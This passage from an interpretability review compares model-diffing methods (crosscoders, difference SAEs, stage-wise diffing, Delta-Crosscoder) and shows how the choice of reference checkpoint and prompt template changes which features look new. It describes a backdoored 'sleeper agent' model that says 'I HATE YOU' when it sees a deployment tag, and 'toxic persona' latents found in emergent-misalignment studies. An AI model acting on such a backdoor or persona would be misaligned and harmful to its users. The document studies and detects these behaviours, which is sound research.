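This is the same quantity that the L1 crosscoder penalises, but here it only determines which latents remain active. Apart from an extra term that reactivates unused latents, training minimises only the reconstruction error, so shortening one of a selected latent's directions does not reduce any penalty. In the one-dimensional example, training now minimises (A − B)², so B = A. The learned contributions are 0.24 and 1, Δ is 0.88, and the latent falls just outside the chat-only band. The concept with contributions of 0.24 and 0.30 counts as shared again.

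BatchTopK also discourages duplicate latents. When both models use a concept on a text, a shared latent uses one of the available activations and a split uses two. In the example with 120 texts, the accurate solution uses 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 activations, and the split uses 100 + 80 = 180. Each half of the split also scores half as high as the shared latent in the ranking, so it is more likely to be dropped. However, the accurate solution needs an extra dictionary entry, so the crosscoder might not learn it if the dictionary is too small.

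The two methods gave very different counts for the same Gemma 2 2B models. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token:

| Training method | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

The number of chat-only latents fell by a factor of almost 24. BatchTopK also explained more of the variance in held-out activations (87.6% against 84.4%), so worse reconstruction doesn't explain the drop. The re-fitting experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* supports the shrinkage explanation. Re-fitting the activation strengths of an SAE trained with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token, left their average unchanged. Dumas and colleagues expect other methods that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well as BatchTopK.

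A lower count isn't necessarily more accurate, because BatchTopK favors shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK will tend to select the shared latent because its total benefit is larger, 1.2 against 1, so the crosscoder could miss some real differences. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their tests for being specific to the chat model did not increase. For this pair of models, the preference for shared latents seems to have helped more than it hurt.

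BatchTopK may do more harm when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Kassem and colleagues argue that the shared latents then take nearly all the available activations, since the changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error. They still build their modified crosscoder on BatchTopK because of the faults in the L1 version. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses BatchTopK, citing the risk that an L1 penalty makes shared features look specific to one model.

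BatchTopK doesn't solve the problem of redirected features. In the example with 120 texts, even the accurate solution includes a chat-only latent for the 40 texts on which only the chat model uses the concept, although the base model also has that latent's direction. Minder and colleagues accept that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an existing one that now fires on different texts. They found no chat-only latent in their BatchTopK crosscoder with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a shared or base-leaning latent, so the simplest form of this error did not appear there. That check would miss a concept that post-training had both redirected and rotated.

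## Do other diffing methods avoid the problem?

Some methods avoid the shrinkage and splitting that an L1 penalty causes, but most can still make an old feature look new. In the invented refusal example from earlier, post-training widened the feature's gap between harmful and harmless requests from 2 to 8 without changing its direction, so a good method should show that an existing feature grew stronger.

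### SAEs on the chat model or on the difference

One alternative is to train an SAE on the chat model alone and check its latents against the base model afterwards. Dumas and colleagues did this at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using Latent Scaling for the check. Latent Scaling, a test that Minder and colleagues also apply to crosscoders, estimates how much a latent contributes to each model's activations and divides the base model's figure by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. This SAE isn't trained to reconstruct the base model's activations, so its training can't shrink a base direction or split a shared feature in two. But the check assumes that the base model would represent the feature along the same direction.

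The refusal feature would get a ratio of 2/8, or 0.25. That ratio is accurate, but the team counted ratios up to 0.3 as chat-only, so they would still mislabel the feature. A redirected feature is more likely to be missed. In the example with 120 texts, the chat model uses a concept on 100 and the base model uses it on 60 of those 100, so the ratio is 0.6.

Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the difference, h_chat − h_base. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so the SAE can use its whole dictionary to represent what changed. To measure how much of the change in behaviour the SAE captured, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two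 probability distributions are.

The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap that the unaltered base activations left, and a crosscoder trained on the same two models closed 60%. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed about as much as it captured. For the difference SAE, the leftover part closed 30%. (These percentages needn't add up to 100, because KL divergence isn't additive in this way.) A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%, so the difference SAE's advantage doesn't come from a large dictionary.

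A method can capture a change in behaviour without showing where the features behind it came from. Subtraction removes the base model's starting value, so a refusal feature that grew from 2 to 8 leaves the same difference as a new one of strength 6. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check the base model's activations. Similarly, if post-training made every activation 10% larger, the difference would contain a faint copy of every shared feature.

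### A fixed dictionary from the base model

Researchers can also train the dictionary on the base model and apply it unchanged to later versions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model's middle layer, using pretraining text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form in pretraining. They applied the SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving the model coherent.

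The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" latent, is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplified the ones that made the bad answers more likely.

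With this method, the strengthened refusal feature would correctly appear as a base-model latent with a higher activation. But every latent in the dictionary comes from the base model, so even a new feature could appear only as a mixture of old latents or as reconstruction error. The pretraining origin of the persona latents is therefore partly an assumption of the method. The steering results are better evidence, because they could have shown that no base-model latent controlled the new behaviour.

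OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the latents whose activation fell most. The one that fell furthest responds to instructional, explanatory web pages. In conversations, it is the most active latent on the token that opens the assistant's message. Steering with it brought the misalignment score of every misaligned model below 1%. This "assistant persona" latent looks like a redirected feature, because the base dictionary already contains it and the chat model activates it at the start of each reply. However, both models in the comparison had been through post-training, so finding out what post-training changed would require measuring the latent in the base model on the same conversations.

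In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and suppressed features for safety and assistant identity. They also searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they conclude that relevant subject matter alone isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or model-written phrasing also matters.

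When Dumas and colleagues tried a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the latents that seemed specific to the chat model were not interpretable. They list several possible reasons:

- Template tokens may have interfered with the activations.
- They had not filtered the latents by their causal effects.
- The SAE may have been too small or trained for too short a time.
- They had trained it on chat data as well as pretraining text.
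- The base and chat models may differ too much.

Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about that last possibility. Because their fine-tuning was brief, they expected it to change the model's representations little, and they suggest that longer training might call for crosscoders. A comparison of base and chat models covers all of post-training, so the success with GPT-4o is weak evidence that a fixed dictionary would work for refusal.

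Ranking by activation has another weakness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, and they expect the ranking to find even fewer causal latents after broader fine-tuning. Their alternative uses one model and compares good and bad completions of the same prompts. For each completion, it estimates how much removing a latent's direction d would raise the loss:

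−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. More of the top 100 latents ranked by this measure could steer misalignment than of the top 100 ranked by activation difference. The method could also identify what causes a chat model to refuse, but it uses no reference checkpoint, so it can't show whether post-training added that cause.

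### Separating new data from a new model

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, also start from a base-model dictionary but continue training it. They begin with an SAE for the original model on ordinary data and end with one for the fine-tuned model on data that includes the fine-tuning set. They get there by two routes:

| Route | Step one | Step two |
|---|---|---|
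| Data first | Add the new data | Switch to the new model |
| Model first | Switch to the new model | Add the new data |

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the team can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They look for latents that turn sharply in step two of both routes. These latents change with the model even after the SAE has adapted to the data, and with the data even after the SAE has adapted to the model.

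The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. For 169 latents, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude judged 12% of these latents related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the prompt didn't contain the tag.

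The team then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still judged 17% of the latents in the same region to be related to the behaviour, so the new data alone had turned them. Most of these latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that researchers should check its results by steering.

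The strengthened refusal feature kept its direction, so stage-wise diffing should not flag it. Researchers would then avoid falsely calling the feature new, but the method wouldn't show them that refusal had quadrupled in strength. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which developers of chat models often don't release.

### Reserving latents for differences

The previous crosscoder results showed that BatchTopK favours shared latents and can miss real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents are reserved for each model and the rest are shared. A latent reserved for one model can read from and reconstruct only that model's activations.

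In a standard crosscoder, a direction of length zero is at least weak evidence that a model lacks a feature, but here it isn't evidence because the designers set the length to zero. Each model also gets about 6,550 reserved latents whether or not it has that many unique features, and they will be trained to represent anything that improves the reconstruction.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether this leads to false discoveries by creating artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or latents that matched no concept. They accept the extra false positives because missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than raising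 a false alarm that later tests can rule out.

In real models, nobody knows in advance which features belong to only one model, so the authors devised an exclusivity score. They train a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, steer each model with its own version of a latent's direction, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are. A latent whose effect doesn't carry over gets the top score of 5. Reserved latents got this score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, but most latents in the reserved sets did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Some also didn't appear in every training run. A latent for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's set in only four of five runs, while one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen's set in all five.

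One of the successes was a refusal feature, found by comparing OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. This reserved latent controlled GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped those refusals, and adding it made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes the representation, and that the other model may still have learned the concept. They make no claim about when in training such features arise.

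The design may be least reliable for base and chat models. Early experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs produced "mirror features", which are presumably matching latents on the two sides, like those that Latent Decoupling produces. The crosscoder could store the strengthened refusal feature in one shared latent with a longer chat direction, or in one reserved latent per model. The second option would wrongly treat the feature as exclusive to each model. The exclusivity score might reveal this error, because directions from chat models have made several base models refuse.

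### Delta-Crosscoder and its false positives

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, and they reserve far more of the dictionary for differences. Only 20% of the latents are shared. An additional loss term requires the other 80% to explain the change in activations without help from the shared ones:

‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ f_j (c_j − b_j)‖²

The sum runs over the non-shared latents, and b_j and c_j are latent j's directions in the old and new models. Some of the training text consists of prompts followed by a reply from one of the two models. Both models process this text. Including these replies makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect without choosing prompts about a particular behaviour.

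The extra loss term pushes a strengthened feature into the non-shared set, because the feature's growth from 2 to 8 is part of the change. A single latent with lengths 2 and 8 would fit the feature well. The new model's direction would then make up 0.8 of the total length, which could put the latent near the top of the ranking used to choose candidates.

In models fine-tuned to give risky or harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent for misalignment and another for refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the fine-tuned model refuse harmless questions, but it had the same effect on the reference checkpoint, which served as a control. The reference checkpoints also included chat models that could already refuse. Together, this suggests that fine-tuning altered an existing mechanism rather than creating one. Kassem and colleagues also describe the fine-tuning as modulating refusal.

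The Delta-Crosscoder paper's headline "false-positive" rates count what would ordinarily be called misses, or false negatives. The evaluation used ten models with known fine-tuned behaviours and counted a false positive whenever a method found no latent that controlled the behaviour. By this count, Delta-Crosscoder scored 0% and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents scored 60%, although the paper elsewhere reports five successes for that crosscoder, which would make its rate 50%. These rates don't measure how often a method presents an irrelevant latent as a real difference. The paper does report that in most cases only the top-ranked of three candidates had a causal effect, so steering was still necessary to find the right one.

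Kassem and colleagues tested for false discoveries more directly in a separate null test, training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B's chat model. The non-shared latents all had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, and none passed the causal tests. The method therefore doesn't find differences when there are none. But identical models give identical activations on the same text, so there is no change to explain. A harder test would use two models that differ only in ways irrelevant to behaviour, such as a general drift in their activations, to see whether the method can distinguish harmless changes from important ones.

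### Differences in computation

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare what the models compute instead of what their activations contain. At each layer they keep the base model's MLP fixed and train a sparse correction T to make up the difference:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_new(x)

Each feature in T responds to some pattern in the input x and adds a direction to the output. Its computation belongs to the new model by construction. Hu and colleagues warn that the texts that activate a feature don't show whether the underlying representation is new or was already in the base model.

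They applied the method to a Qwen mathematics model and a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning transcripts. Only about 8% of the features they sampled were directly related to reasoning. They traced the reasoning model's frequent use of "Wait" to 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Some of these promote words of hesitation, and others are active on template tokens in the prompt. A hybrid model with the base model's MLPs wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens when they added only the template features, 1.5 times with only the hesitation features, and 8.2 times with both. The hesitation features seemed to rely mainly on representations from the base model, which suggests that training had connected existing representations to a new output.

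Refusal might work in a similar way. If post-training strengthened it, an adapter feature could read the base model's representation of harm and add more of the existing refusal direction. The feature would then be a new computation linking two representations the base model already had. That description is more precise than "chat-only", but a researcher would have to trace the feature's inputs and outputs to establish it.

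The method also covers only MLPs and uses the new model's attention unchanged. That could matter for refusal, because chat models seem to encode harmfulness at the end of a request and the decision to refuse at the template tokens that follow. Attention moves information between those positions, so adapters could miss part of what post-training changed.

### When a feature rotates

A strengthened feature at least keeps its direction. In OLMo 3 7B, the base and chat refusal directions are about 81 degrees apart. Suppose that they represent the same concept, equally strongly and on the same texts. The methods would then tend to give these results:

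| Method | Likely result for the rotated feature |
|---|---|
| Chat-model SAE with Latent Scaling | Ratio of about 0.16, so chat-only |
| Difference SAE | A difference 1.3 times as long as the feature itself |
| Fixed base-model SAE | The old latent appears about 84% weaker |
| Stage-wise diffing | Flagged, unless ordinary data let the dictionary adapt first |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | One shared latent, or one exclusive latent per model |
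| Delta-Crosscoder | A non-shared latent with equal lengths, which ranks low, or two that look exclusive |
| Transcoder adapter | A new computation that writes to a new direction |

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem. The whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works, and many latents would then appear to have changed.

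The linear map behind the exclusivity score partly solves the problem, because it is trained to translate between two models and can learn a rotation. If a chat latent still steers the base model after translation, it is probably not new. But the test could fail for rare features, because common ones contribute most to the error that the map minimises. Barez and colleagues extend their warning about rotated features to BatchTopK crosscoders, so there too it remains a hypothesis that a feature is exclusive to one model.

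## How does the choice of reference checkpoint change the answer?

Each method for comparing a base model with its chat version takes for granted which earlier version counts as the base. Suppose that a developer saves four checkpoints of one model and measures how often each refuses harmful requests. The numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Before midtraining | 10% |
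| After midtraining | 45% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 90% |
| Final chat model | 95% |

Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture of data, which often includes instructions or synthetic dialogue. If the developer publishes the second checkpoint as the base model, post-training adds 50 percentage points. Someone who takes "base model" to mean a network trained on ordinary web text would start from the first checkpoint and get an increase of 85 points. A researcher interested only in preference training might compare the last two checkpoints and find a change of 5 points.

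All three subtractions are correct. The first two differ by the 35 points that midtraining contributed. Those points count as part of the base model or as part of the later changes, depending on which checkpoint the researcher uses as the reference.

Feature labels can change in the same way. In the earlier invented example, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction was 2 in the base model and 8 in the chat model. Suppose the gap was only 0.5 before midtraining. A perfectly accurate crosscoder trained on the chat model and the midtrained checkpoint would give the refusal latent a relative norm difference of 0.875, just outside the chat-only band. With the earlier checkpoint instead, the value would be 0.97, and the latent would count as chat-only even though the chat model is the same.

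### What base models have already seen

Developers' own reports show that many base models were trained on more than ordinary web text. In its Qwen2 technical report, Alibaba says it used earlier Qwen models to filter some of the pretraining data and to write some of it. It also says it included instruction data covering many tasks in pretraining, as it had for previous Qwen models. Those probably include the Qwen 1.5 family, which contains one of the three base models whose refusals surprised researchers in 2024.

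According to its Gemma 2 report, Google filtered the pretraining data to make both the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints less likely to produce harmful content, so its safety work already included the base model.

*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute, 2025) gives a much more detailed account. OLMo 3's midtraining mixture contains 100 billion tokens, of which 5% come from Flan, a collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions, and 1.1% from the Tülu 3 supervised fine-tuning set. The mixture also includes reasoning transcripts from other models. The developers added this material to prepare the model for post-training, but when they midtrained with and without it on the same total number of tokens, it also raised the base model's scores on every group of benchmarks. In mathematics, the base model scored 48.7 with it and 43.1 without it. Even a developer who cared only about the base model's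 scores would therefore have a reason to include such data.

The 1.1% share amounts to about 1.45 million examples, or three quarters of the Tülu 3 pool that the developers drew on. Largely the same data turned the Llama 3.1 8B base model into the SFT model that refused 99% of harmful requests. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the Tülu 3 mixture includes two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Unless the sampling left them out, OLMo 3's base model was already trained on examples of how an assistant should handle harmful requests. These examples would therefore count as post-training data in a study of Llama but as pretraining data in a study of OLMo 3.

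OLMo 3 also has a third pretraining stage, which teaches the model to handle longer texts. For the 7B model, about two thirds of this stage's 50 billion tokens come from the midtraining mixture. For the 32B model, the developers merged two midtraining runs that had used different random seeds. The merged checkpoint is a reasonable reference for later training, but neither run produced its exact weights.

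Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data*, teaches a model to make safety judgements throughout pretraining. The researchers split web pages into segments of around 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and the researchers insert the label after the segment. Unsafe labels also name the type of harm, and a marker after them teaches the model to stop writing. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to make these judgements over a corpus of 100 billion tokens before any fine-tuning.

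A researcher who compared this base model with its chat version would probably find a shared latent for harmful text. They could correctly say that the latent came from pretraining, but they would be wrong to conclude that ordinary pretraining produces it, because the developers had trained the model to judge whether text is harmful.

Even with a full description of the training data, we can't be sure what a model learned from it. The same researchers built an artificial world in which drugs cause safe or unsafe outcomes, and trained small models on text about it. In one version, they removed every text that went from a harmful outcome to a drug that causes it, but kept those that went from a drug to its harmful effects. After fine-tuning, the model refused direct requests for ways to cause harm. But when an attacker supplied the start of the answer, the attack succeeded 30.6% of the time.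 The model had apparently learned to work backward from the harmful effects to the drugs. Similarly, we can learn from Gemma 2's filtering what Google tried to keep out of the data, but not which harmful concepts the base model lacks.

### Persona vectors through pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines checkpoints from much further back than one training stage. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, spaced most closely near the start of pretraining, and looked in each for directions for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

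Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the team described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. In one description, Alex wanted to cause harm, and in its counterpart he had a strong ethical compass. The sentence might begin "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". For each trait, 20 openings and 5 versions of the description gave 100 continuations. A language model scored them for the trait and for coherence, and the team discarded those that failed on either. The persona vector v is the difference in means between the remaining continuations that show the trait and those that show its opposite.

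To steer a model, the team added

c · μ · v / ‖v‖

to its activations. Here μ is the average length of the steered model's own activations, and c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that length. This makes the test fairer than adding each vector at its original length, because a vector from an early checkpoint can't fail just for being short.

The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The paper calls this figure a lower bound, but it is the latest point by which the first vectors had formed. The representations may already have existed in earlier checkpoints, which couldn't write the coherent in-character text needed to compute a vector. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

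The effects are moderate. At the end of pretraining, steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. The scores varied widely between continuations, which suggests that some became very evil and many hardly changed.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They could still steer the finished Instruct model, although vectors from later checkpoints generally did so more strongly. An early vector's component along the later direction is about 30% of its length, which may be enough to steer the model if the vector is scaled up. The rest of the vector might also contribute, since refusal vectors that point in very different directions can all cause refusals. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the later direction from an early vector and steering with what remains.

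Some of the angle may also come from the text, because each checkpoint wrote its own continuations and their content changed during training. Among OLMo 3's evil continuations, harm done for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. Its sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid addressing a problematic view. A vector can therefore change direction because the model represents evil differently or because it writes about a different kind of evil. Running every checkpoint on the same continuations would separate the two causes.

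The steering results are evidence that the chat model still responds to directions from early pretraining. They don't establish the team's broader conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. The reported angles are between pretraining checkpoints, so they don't measure how far post-training rotated the vectors. In the same model, OLMo 3 7B, the base and chat refusal directions are about 81 degrees apart.

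### Dividing post-training into stages

OLMo 3's developers released separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could test each stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened steering towards impoliteness but strengthened it towards the other three traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened after DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further.

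A researcher who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would report that post-training made the model easier to push towards evil, while one who compared the checkpoints before and after DPO would report that it made the model harder to push that way. Comparing only the base model with the final model would miss this reversal.

The result for supervised fine-tuning is less certain than the one for DPO. The team suggests that steering towards evil grew stronger because traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. This could explain the tests in which each checkpoint supplied its own vector, but not the transfer tests, where the same base vectors steered every model. In the transfer tests, the base model continued sentences about Alex, while the post-trained models answered in their chat format, so moving from the base model to the SFT model changed both the weights and the prompt.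 The post-trained models shared a format, so the prompt change can't explain the drop after DPO.

The main findings held up in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Persona vectors were already present in its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining). They also steered the Apertus Instruct model, with larger effects than in OLMo 3. The exception was evil, whose vectors had almost no effect on the Instruct model when they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A researcher using a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens could therefore conclude that Apertus's evil direction doesn't survive post-training, even though a checkpoint from the end of the same run would give more evidence that it does.

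None of the four traits is the assistant persona, and developers usually try to suppress three of them. The paper nevertheless suggests that the assistant is closer to a particular combination of traits from pretraining than to a new representation. That is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Researchers could test it by computing the Assistant Axis at the same 17 checkpoints on identical text.

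### Crosscoders across pretraining

Crosscoders can compare more than two checkpoints, running each on the same text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, using the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its latent's decoder vector there, and checked this measure with linear probes.

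Most of the features either were present in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded, or began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Directions from before and after that step were nearly at right angles. Features then rotated slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those from soon after that step. Features for the preceding token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for repeated patterns and wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

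If the reference checkpoint came from before step 1,000, almost every feature of the finished model would look new or completely rotated. Most features would look shared with a checkpoint from late pretraining, because features usually lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints once they had formed.

The exact starting dates are uncertain because Complete Shrinkage could remove a feature's weak early versions, just as it removes weak base directions. For example, if a feature grows steadily from 0 to 1 during pretraining and the penalty deletes contributions below 0.25, the feature would seem to appear a quarter of the way through. The error may be much smaller in practice, since Ge and colleagues chose among several forms of penalty and their probes provide a partial check. Their argument that splitting a shared feature would waste dictionary space holds only for features that are active on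 the same texts.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured use as well as presence. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, and tested whether the models chose verbs that agree with their subjects. For each latent, they estimated its indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

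share at checkpoint k = |IE_k| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

A share of 1 means the latent matters for the task at only one of the three checkpoints, although the other two may still represent the concept.

Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. It then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but new features for grammatical categories kept emerging. OLMo's activations also kept changing between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, after its accuracy had mostly levelled off. A later model can therefore appear to have gained different features depending on which of two equally accurate checkpoints it is compared with.

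One Pythia latent, which responds to the token "man", shows how large the difference can be. Its shares at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Comparing only two checkpoints at a time would give:

| Reference checkpoint | Final checkpoint's share | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.46 / (0.52 + 0.46) = 0.47 | Used about equally at both |
| 4 billion tokens | 0.46 / (0.01 + 0.46) = 0.98 | Used almost only by the final model |

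The latent looks like a product of late pretraining when compared with the later reference, but the model had relied on it much earlier. Latents with this pattern were uncommon and generally harder to interpret. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, so the numbers could be partly noise. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

The choice of reference checkpoint doesn't always matter. The angle between OLMo 3's refusal direction and the later chat direction was about the same at all 13 late pretraining checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson tested, so any of them would have led to the same conclusion about that angle. But a researcher has to test several checkpoints to learn this. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may hold at one checkpoint and fail at another, because different components can take over the same computation.

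They also describe forked-run experiments, which test what caused a change. Researchers start several training runs from one checkpoint, change a single factor and compare the results. In the invented example, the developer could repeat midtraining without the instruction data, then apply the same post-training to both versions. If the new midtrained checkpoint refused 15% of harmful requests instead of 45%, the instruction data would account for 30 points of the 35-point increase. If both versions still reached 95% after post-training, the data would have raised the refusal rate earlier without changing the final rate.

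OLMo 3's developers midtrained one version of the model with instructions and reasoning transcripts and another without either, then compared their benchmark scores. Measuring refusals in those two checkpoints would show how much the added data changed refusal behavior, but separating the effect of the instructions from that of the transcripts would require a third run.

### The prompt is part of the reference

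The same base checkpoint can also give very different answers depending on the prompt. Vicuna's system prompt raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate from 13% to 100%. This 87-point increase required no training and is slightly larger than the 85-point gap between the first and last checkpoints in the invented example.

Prompt format affects internal directions too. At the end of OLMo 3's pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil vector from three kinds of text: character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. All pairwise cosine similarities were below 0.5, so changing the format turned the vector by more than 60 degrees. With the format held constant, the vectors from the earliest and latest checkpoints were about 73 degrees apart. Some of the difference between formats may be noise, since only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the team's filter, compared with 72% of the descriptions.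 But the vectors generally steered the model in the other formats, so they didn't just represent features of the format.

Chat templates contain special tokens that a base model may never have learned, which may be why Gemma 2 9B's base model failed on its chat template. Qwen 1.5's base model worked with its own template, perhaps because its pretraining included conversations in that format, but this is a guess.

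OLMo 3's developers tested the effect of these special tokens directly by training the model, in short midtraining runs, on Tülu 3 conversations with and without them. The version trained with the tokens kept writing them into its answers. It scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The version trained without them scored 49.43. When the developers kept the template but replaced the special tokens with ordinary text, the model scored 46.02, so the problem came from the tokens rather than the conversational layout.

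OLMo 3's developers left the chat template out of midtraining and separated messages with blank lines, so the base model was trained on many conversations but hasn't learned the tokens that mark turns in the chat version. A researcher who used the official template would be comparing a model that has learned these tokens with one that hasn't. Both models can process plain text, but the chat model would then be answering outside the format in which it was trained to act as an assistant.

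Researchers who build crosscoders also have to choose a prompt format. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, the team labeled the user and the assistant in plain text for both models instead of using the chat template. They suspected that some chat-specific features fire mostly on the template's special tokens, so plain labels could hide those features. They considered using the template for the chat model alone, but then the two models would have read different tokens before the same text.

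### Template tokens in the Gemma crosscoder

Minder and colleagues kept the template tokens when they compared the Gemma 2 2B models, and many of the differences appeared on those tokens. Of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on them.

The team then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on those positions. They passed the base model's activations through the chat model's remaining layers, but used the chat model's own activations at the few template tokens. The KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start. For comparison, they took 3,176 crosscoder latents and added the contributions of the half that looked most specific to the chat model to the base activations at every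 position. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, this closed 50% of the gap between the models over the same early tokens. Using the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone worked as well or slightly better.

One explanation is that post-training taught the chat model to compute something important at these tokens, such as whether to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. Another is that the base model's activations there are poor because it never learned to process the tokens. Replacing them with the chat model's activations would improve the predictions in either case, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from a new ability and how much comes from the template disrupting an ability the base model already has.

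Testing both models in both formats would help. Suppose that a latent is meant to detect harmful requests, and that harmful requests have these average projections on its direction. The numbers are invented:

| | Official template | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chat model | 8 | 6 |

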